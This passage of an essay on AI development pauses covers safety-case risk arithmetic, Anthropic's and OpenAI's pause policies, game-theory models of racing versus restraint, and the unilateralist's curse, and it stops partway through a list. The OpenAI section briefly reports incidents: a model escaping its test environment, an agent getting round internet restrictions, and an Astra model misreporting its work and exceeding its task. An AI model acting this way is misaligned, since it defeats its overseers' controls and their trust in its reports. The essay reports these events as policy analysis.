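Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is. The second term is then 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times larger than Mangano's figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the physicists made a mistake, so calculating the first term more precisely would barely change the total. A second, equally reliable argument with independent flaws would help far more. The two would both be flawed only once in 100 million cases, which would reduce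 the total to 10⁻¹⁴.

Such a mistake happened in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force in the Castle Bravo test because its designers had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would hardly react.

A safety case for AI has the same weakness, and its arguments are much less mature than those of particle physics. Suppose a developer concludes that a training run has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the safety case is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or 50 times the developer's figure. A regulator should therefore spend more time finding out how often similar arguments have failed than examining the number in a safety case.

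Arguments for danger can be flawed too, but the danger becomes negligible only if they are almost certainly wrong. If an argument implies a 50% risk, and the risk would be 1% if the argument were flawed, then an even chance of a flaw gives a total risk of 25.5%. A 90% chance of a flaw still gives 5.9%. Doubt has a larger proportional effect on very low estimates, which it can easily multiply by 50.

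Critics might object that this reasoning would let anyone stop any experiment by imagining a flaw. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* decision, considers a similar objection known as Pascal's mugging, where someone uses the threat of an enormous disaster to make a tiny probability seem decisive. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair reply, but it relies on the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The collider's critics also needed some reason to think that disaster was likely if the physicists were wrong, and they had very little.

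### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to choose a trigger in advance. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards and listed the capabilities that would require stricter ones. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance in October 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious. It began to require a positive case that a model was well short of the dangerous capabilities, which brought the policy closer to a safety case. It also dropped one trigger for stricter safeguards, an early level of a model's ability to operate and copy itself without human help, because it decided that this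 level didn't warrant them.

Anthropic had also expected that when a model reached a threshold, other people would see the danger and agree to act. In February 2026 it admitted that this mostly hadn't happened, and blamed what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models are available before such studies finish.

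In May 2025, Anthropic added the safeguards despite this uncertainty. Unclear evidence was enough for a company deciding about its own product, especially since the safeguards were affordable, but it was a weak basis for persuading governments or competitors to do the same.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer commits the company to pausing, even alone, whenever safeguards fall short. The company argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

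1. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

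Outside these situations, the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the argument for safety is adequate. If that argument relies heavily on other companies' models also being dangerous, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must also approve. For a highly capable model, an outside expert must review the risk report if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the risk. The expert can criticise Anthropic publicly but has no power to stop it.

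The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has replaced firm commitments with arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable. That is a serious weakness, since a safety case is only as demanding as the person who judges it. But the earlier commitments also depended on Anthropic, which could change the thresholds and had already done so. A later edition of the policy lists four more revisions by July 2026.

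### OpenAI's pauses and shelved release

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its own work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two separate reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The Astra finding was a trigger in the usual sense, though OpenAI acted before confirming it. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) emphasises the model that had escaped from its test environment.

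For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned run until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment. The burden of proof for that run had shifted to showing that it was safe.

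OpenAI also introduced a much smaller trigger. When its monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to work out whether it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Unclear results therefore lead to a halt, as under a safety case, but each halt affects one activity and can end once someone finds the explanation. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

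In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. A week later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests, where it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and sometimes went beyond its task without asking. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base, so it halted the product but not the research behind it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

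OpenAI then proposed a broader rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for these documents to amount to safety cases, but doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

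OpenAI's guidelines cover training methods, containment and monitoring, but not the use of models inside the company or by customers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of recognition at which training must stop. This trigger is part of a safety case and is aimed at models that behave well only under test. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as a process the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release.

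### Incidents, test results and arguments

OpenAI's September training pause followed an incident, the August slowdown followed an incident and a preliminary finding, and the cancelled release followed poor test results. Each decision came after people had observed something about an existing system, and none depended on accepting that superintelligence would take over.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced Anthropic's most recent delay, which moved the initial training of its next major model from November to January, a postponement of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he denied any safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted stronger security and better alignment before it trained a more capable system, and said it would wait longer if they weren't ready by January. Smaller research projects continued.

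Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its protections are good enough. The blog concedes that there probably was some delay, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule.

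Amodei also wants a restraint that does not depend on any finding. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. It has asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, arguing that AI may soon be able to build its own successor. That argument is about a future system, and a law based on it would set a much stronger precedent than a delay that one company can end when it likes.

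Some technologies have been restricted without a disaster. Berg and his colleagues paused their experiments without an accident, and the United States banned CFC spray cans on the basis of a theory. But those measures were narrow, and the people affected had alternatives, such as other experiments or other ways to spray deodorant. The government restricted virus research only after accidents, and the world agreed to limit CFCs only after scientists had found the ozone hole. Four famous cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that people accept weaker evidence for a halt when they have little to give up, as they should under expected-value reasoning. A long halt to AI development would require people to give up a great deal, and its supporters are asking governments to accept it largely on the basis of arguments.

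### For and against evidence-based AI policy

Many researchers want governments to base AI regulation on evidence, not speculation. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued in *Science* that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce more evidence. Rules based on guesses can restrict harmless work, protect large companies, or focus on the wrong danger. Anthropic's abandoned trigger and the virus projects that the US government halted and then allowed to resume are small examples. Supporters of this view can also cite Bostrom's warning that a premature pause may discredit later ones.

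Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is irreplaceable but warn that a government that sets the standard too high will systematically neglect risks that are harder to study. They cite tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 as industries that used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. The comparison is inexact because much of the evidence about AI takeover doesn't exist yet, whereas those companies were disputing substantial data that scientists already had on smoking and carbon dioxide.

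That difference weakens the tobacco comparison as an accusation, but it makes waiting more dangerous. Smoking killed people one at a time, so doctors could count the deaths and governments could still act. Learning from use or from accidents works only for harms that society can survive. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation says that aviation learned from its accidents, but he urges AI regulators not to wait for a catastrophe in the same way.

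Casper and colleagues propose that governments should first make it easier to find and study the risks. They set out 15 regulatory goals for this, and find that the EU, the United States, China and four other countries all have considerable room to adopt more such policies. Narayanan and Kapoor's robust policies have a similar purpose, so people who disagree about the danger can support much of this programme. OpenAI has gone beyond asking for more information. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and prefers "meaningful action over policy perfection". He is the company's chief global affairs officer, so readers may wonder which requirements OpenAI would accept.

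Even with better evidence, some results will be unclear. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how he would know. The company's biology trial suggests one practical difficulty. If a careful study takes nine months and a developer releases a stronger model every three, the results will describe a model three generations old. A government that insisted on good evidence about the newest model would have to hold it back until the study was finished, so evidence-based policy could itself require slower development.

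## How a rival changes the choice

A government can hold back an AI model until it has better evidence, but only if it has authority over the developer, so rivals abroad may carry on. In Gan's model the rival only set a deadline, but a real rival may speed up or slow down depending on what it expects the other side to do. Two governments that both fear a catastrophe may therefore race towards one. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when this would happen.

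### A game for two governments

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two governments each decide whether to race to superintelligence or restrain their developers. All the benefits of superintelligence are worth 1, and receiving none of them is worth 0. If both governments restrain their developers, they develop superintelligence slowly and safely and share the benefits equally. A government that races alone takes 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for its rival, at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both race, they again share the benefits equally, but the risk is 20%. A catastrophe lowers each government's payoff by C, whoever caused it.

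| This government | Its rival | Risk | This government's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0% | 0.5 |
| Races | Holds back | 15% | 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C = 0.765 − 0.15C |
| Holds back | Races | 15% | 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C = 0.085 − 0.15C |
| Races | Races | 20% | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2C = 0.4 − 0.2C |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when C is below about 1.8 (0.765 − 0.15C > 0.5). If the rival races, racing is better when C is below 6.3 (0.4 − 0.2C > 0.085 − 0.15C).

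When C is below 1.8, racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both governments race and get at most 0.4, although joint restraint would have given each of them 0.5. Between 1.8 and 6.3, they are in a trust game, in which each prefers joint restraint but races if it expects the other to race. Above 6.3, each does better to hold back even if the other races.

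A government with a C of 0 thinks a catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing while its rival takes everything. A government with a C of 3 thinks it would lose three times as much in a catastrophe as it could gain from superintelligence. In the trust game, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same, and C also determines that threshold. The minimum probability is 86% at a C of 2, 47% at 3 and 12% at 5.

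The thresholds also depend on how much the winner takes. If a lone racer took 0.7 and left 0.3, the trust game would apply for values of C from about 0.6 to 2.9.

Company leaders have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and models a firm that, when the risk is high enough, wants to stop only if its rival stops. The two statements would fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as they fit this model, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The two situations differ in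 whether a company would keep its promise to stop if it were sure that the others were keeping theirs and that nobody could catch it cheating.

### When one side thinks the danger is small

So far both governments have agreed about the risks. Now suppose that C is 3 for both, but one government believes the risks are a tenth as large (1.5% if one government races and 2% if both do). That government will race whatever its rival does, because by its own estimates racing is worth 0.84 and restraint 0.5 if the rival holds back, and racing is worth 0.43 and restraint 0.05 if the rival races.

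The more worried government can predict that its rival will race. It expects −0.2 if it races too and −0.365 if it holds back alone, so it also races. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race, even when the other considers that race worse than getting nothing.

A disagreement much smaller than tenfold can still lead to a race. At a C of 3, a government will race against a restrained rival if it estimates the risk of racing alone at less than about 10%. Two governments whose advisers put that risk at 9% and 15% would end up racing, even though their estimates are close by the standards of this debate.

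The confident government also expects less from the race (0.43) than it would get from joint restraint (0.5). It should therefore accept an agreement that both sides could enforce, even if it doesn't change its mind about the danger. Persuading it that the risk is higher would help, and so would making it harder for either side to race alone.

### "If we don't build it, they will"

People who oppose restraint often argue that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay that disputes this argument, attributes it to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others. The argument combines two claims, that holding back would achieve nothing and that it would be worse if the rival built superintelligence first.

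In the two-player game, restraint by one government lowers the risk even if its rival is certain to race. Holding back reduces the risk from 20% to 15% but gives up 0.315 of the benefits, so it is worthwhile only if C is above 6.3. The reduction depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If a second racer added none, restraint by one side would be pointless.

If a government believes its rival would be less careful, fear of catastrophe can become a reason to race. Suppose it thinks that joining the race would lower the risk from 15% to 10%, because it would probably win and would be more careful. Racing then lowers its expected loss by 0.05C, where C is the loss it expects from a catastrophe, and gains it a larger share of the benefits. The larger C is, the more it wants to race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this reduction in expected loss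 the "saviour premium" and thinks it helps explain why the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified building what they consider dangerous. They can't all be right that their own company is the safest, so at least some of them are racing on a mistaken belief.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that the argument treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its supporters expect. If one side's choice affects the other's, restraint can be worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose C is 1.5 and the rival would certainly answer racing with racing. Holding back would then be the better choice if it gave more than a 38% chance that the rival would hold back too.

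Racing may also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to how the technology behaves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers and undermine liberal democracy, as well as make loss of control more likely. They conclude that the two sides face a trust game. If racing alone added a 5% risk of a war as bad as the catastrophe, the trust game in the example would begin at a C of 1.1 instead of 1.8.

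Others think racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on limiting such weapons. But an army that builds more drones doesn't expect them to destroy its own country. The example shows how governments behave when C is close to zero, and supporters of restraint think C is much higher for superintelligence.

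### How much safety racers give up

A developer in a race can skip some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore win by being more skilled or by choosing a lower safety level, and skill matters more when μ is large.

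Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowered its safety by a tiny amount would raise its chance of winning by 1/μ times that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would also make a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the two effects balance:

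(s × e)/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(e × n).

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. With two teams that are bitter enemies and a μ of 1, s is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. Adding teams or enmity makes disaster more likely.

Surprisingly, information usually makes it worse too. The table applies the model's formulas with a μ of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own skill | If all know everyone's skill |
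|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, when every team's skill is public, a team that is barely ahead has to cut safety to keep its lead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. Against a bitter enemy (e = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, can't tell when the race is close.

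This finding doesn't always support secrecy between rivals. Armstrong and colleagues found that when skill matters little and enmity is low, races are safer if everyone knows everyone's skill than if each team knows only its own. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% when all skills are known and 78% when each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain that information can reveal a close race, which makes rivals more reckless, or a large gap, which eases the pressure on them. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the winner.

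In these models, teams learn how capable their rivals are but not whether those rivals have stopped. In a trust game, a government mainly needs to know whether its rival is holding back, and secrecy about that makes a race more likely.

### Four outcomes

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than total defeat, which corresponds to a C of 0 in the two-player game. A 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues allows it to be much worse. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins while pausing has no such risk. Roussel and colleagues measure C relative to the value of winning safely and find four possible outcomes.

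| Outcome | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they don't |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

Two thresholds determine which outcome applies. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause when

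C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). B measures how much racing improves a state's chances, and equals 0.15 divided by σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The next table gives results for two evenly matched states.

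| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race below a C of | Trust game up to a C of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Pausing is easier to sustain when the winner takes less or when nobody is sure that racing will work.

A large lead changes the outcomes. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, which is more than the 0.15 a laggard gains by racing. Both states race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. In between, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and the leader still wins 62% of the time. The leader's pause alone cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5.7%. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable also holds back, leaving a risky technology unused unless it catches up.

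These results support slower development better than they support a moratorium. In the model, two states that both pause still develop superintelligence, and one of them wins it safely, so the pause is closer to a slowdown than to a halt that might never end. The two-player game makes the same assumption. If joint restraint meant that neither side ever got the benefits, the trust game would begin at a C of 5.1 instead of 1.8, and both governments would prefer a joint race to joint restraint whenever C was below 2.

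The evidence for the 15% risk is also weaker than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base the figure on the 2023 AI Impacts survey and on an older one that gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Neither survey measures how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. If the risk were 5% instead of 15%, evenly matched states would both race up to a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6, when W is 1 and σ is 0.1. Even that result may be too favourable to restraint, because the model uses one number for both the risk a state accepts and the speed it gains. A state that expected to gain full speed at only a 5% risk would be harder to deter.

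The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Anyone can check the formulas, so the conflict of interest matters most for the choice of inputs and for the claim that states increasingly expect loss of control to harm them. The evidence for that claim is largely open letters, American polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. President Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax" in September 2026, which counts against the claim, and a two-state model depends on both leaders being worried.

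### The "suicide region"

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. In his model two players could deploy a powerful AI. Deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth V, of which the player who didn't deploy gets a share S. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. The expected payoffs are:

- for the leader, who deploys: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
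- for the follower, who doesn't: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V is more than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI is 85% likely to be safe and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Each player would rather lead than follow once V is above about 1.2. But if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V is above 2.9. In the range between those two values, which Tan calls the suicide region, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the region extends to a V of 18.8.

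The same cancellation would occur in the two-player game if the risk from a joint race were changed to 15%, the same as for a lone racer. A government whose rival was racing would then compare 0.425 − 0.15C from racing with 0.085 − 0.15C from holding back. Racing would be better at any C, so no catastrophe would be bad enough to make one side hold back alone. But joint restraint would still be stable if C were above 1.8, because two governments that both hold back avoid the catastrophe.

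Tan leaves that possibility out because he studies a race already under way and assumes the rival will deploy. He contrasts his model with the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, who study the choice before the race begins. As Tan describes their result, cooperation can be stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) suggests that adding to a model catastrophic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

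Whether a large C deters racing therefore depends on whether the rival would deploy even if it knew the other side was holding back, and on whether a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely. Tan's cancellation holds only if the rival deploys regardless and the danger is the same with one racer or two. Roussel and colleagues assume that a rival might pause and that a cautious winner is safer than a reckless one.

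Tan's own assumptions give another reason to think waiting may have some value. In his model, the AI becomes safer with every month of research. If the leader held back and the follower deployed even slightly later than the leader would have, the risk would be smaller, and D would no longer cancel out.

In May 2026, Tan predicted that a "warning shot", a disaster that people survive, wouldn't slow the race unless it led to new rules or liabilities, because it would only raise estimates of D. OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against his prediction, but it isn't decisive. The pause was short, and the attack also threatened OpenAI with lawsuits and lost customers, private losses of the kind Tan agrees can deter a developer.

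### One optimist among many

Even without a rival, someone might build a technology that most people think is too dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone but judge separately what that is. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. This is the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a landowner who thought a few would do little harm released them.

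Suppose that launching a superintelligence now would be a mistake, and that five developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

With twenty developers, the chance that at least one is wrong would be about 99%. Five developers could reduce the danger by agreeing to follow a majority vote, since the chance that three or more of them are wrong is only about 6%.

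Real developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are probably not independent. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of a launch would be 20%, and a vote wouldn't lower it. But rivalry makes the curse worse, because in a trust game one developer who underestimates the danger gives the others a reason to race, even if they judge the danger correctly.

The same arithmetic applies when a single refusal can block something useful. If a worthwhile treaty needs five governments to join, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 67% of the time. Before a moratorium exists, both versions of the curse favour development, because one developer can go ahead alone and one government can block a treaty. If a moratorium could end only by unanimous agreement, one overcautious government could keep it in force after it had stopped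 being useful.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers share their evidence before deciding. A developer who finds that nobody else thinks a launch is safe can also treat that as a sign that it is mistaken, or all the developers can defer to a law or a vote. It is less clear who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to build the technology would bias the result towards building, by excluding people who never acquired that ability because they thought the technology too dangerous. Including everyone affected would come closer to the consent that Häggström asks for.

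Following the majority can also suppress good ideas. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since dissenters and whistleblowers have often been right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission as evidence against their principle. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Others can also usually respond if a leak or an invention goes wrong, so a good record with those is little evidence about a launch that nobody could reverse.

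## How rivals can sustain restraint

In a trust game, each side holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. A treaty can create that confidence, but rivals may hold back without one if each can see that a race would leave it worse off. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two companies that care only about their own profits would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them.

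### A moving safety threshold

In the model, each company can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the more capable company sets the frontier. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. It represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations.

Disaster is possible only when the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard may grow with the distance above it, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause does not remove the hazard at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

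At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race, each company's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, developing exactly as fast as the threshold rises, it grows at g(α − β).

Suppose the companies start level with each other and with the threshold. As a multiple of current yearly profit, their future profits are worth:

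- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race

Here r is the rate at which the companies discount later profits. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the real one, which may rise during the race. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ, or λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

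The companies prefer pacing to racing when the hazard is at least as large as the extra profit growth from racing.

For example, using invented numbers, let α be 40%, β 20%, r 30% and g one half. Profits then grow by 20% a year in a joint race and by 10% under joint pacing, so the companies prefer pacing if the hazard is at least 10% a year. If the hazard is 15%, pacing is worth five years of current profit (1/0.2) and racing is worth four (1/0.25).

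### Which outcomes are stable

Two companies may still race even if both would gain from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither company can gain by changing its plan while the other's stays the same. They first consider plans that depend only on the current positions of the companies and the threshold, and find three regions.

1. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), or 10% in the example, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
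2. From there up to (1 − g)α, or 20%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
3. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

The lower cutoff equals the break-even point, where joint pacing and a joint race are worth the same, because a company that races alone sets the frontier. It therefore faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much. If a joint race is worth more than joint pacing, racing alone is too, so no company will keep pacing.

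The upper cutoff comes from the case of a company at the threshold that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the hazard is 15%, the leader could avoid it for a while by slowing to the threshold's speed, but it would give up 20 percentage points of profit growth, so it keeps racing. If the hazard were 25%, the leader would gain by slowing down for a time, even against that rival.

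The middle region, between the two cutoffs, is a trust game. It exists only because each company's progress takes profit from the other. If this effect, β, were zero, the two cutoffs would be equal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this contest for profit from two other parts of the incentive to race, which are impatience and the harm that a company's risk-taking does to its rival.

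Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 4% and 8%, and a 15% hazard would rule out universal racing. If g were 0.1, the cutoffs would rise to 18% and 36%, and the same hazard would lead to a race. Rivals therefore have the least reason to hold back voluntarily when safety research is slowest, which is also when they would need the longest halt.

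The companies' starting point also matters. If they were equally advanced but already above the threshold, and the hazard was a constant 15%, they would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year. Otherwise the lost growth and the danger from existing models would make waiting worth less than racing. Anyone who thinks today's developers are several years ahead of safety can't rely on self-interest to produce a pause that long.

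### Hidden progress

Companies usually develop and test models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new capability becomes visible to the rival, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a lag. A company that has agreed to pace could race in secret during that lag. When the rival finds out, it races too, but it can't take back the lead the first company has built.

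The table continues the example, with a hazard that stays constant once the frontier passes the threshold. The values are in years of current profit.

| Hazard per year | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Equilibria if progress is visible | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 12% | 5 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing | 1.1 years |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing | 3.1 years |
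| 25% | 5 | 2.9 | Pacing | Any |

If rivals learn of each other's progress with any delay, racing becomes an equilibrium again even at a 25% hazard. Secrecy therefore brings back the risk of a race that such a high hazard would otherwise remove. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal progress, which would shorten the delay.

But transparency can't settle a disagreement about the danger. Both companies in the model know the hazard and where the threshold is. If one of them believed the hazard was 8%, it would value a joint race at 5.6 and joint pacing at 5, so it would race no matter how closely the two could watch each other. The model counts only the companies' lost profits from a disaster. Pacing is easier to sustain if they also care about what a disaster would do to everyone else.

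### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know where a dangerous threshold lies. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

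The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, knowing that neither was binding. They then decided how many to buy. Ten groups played each of four versions:

- When the students knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss.
- When they knew that they needed 150 chips but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.
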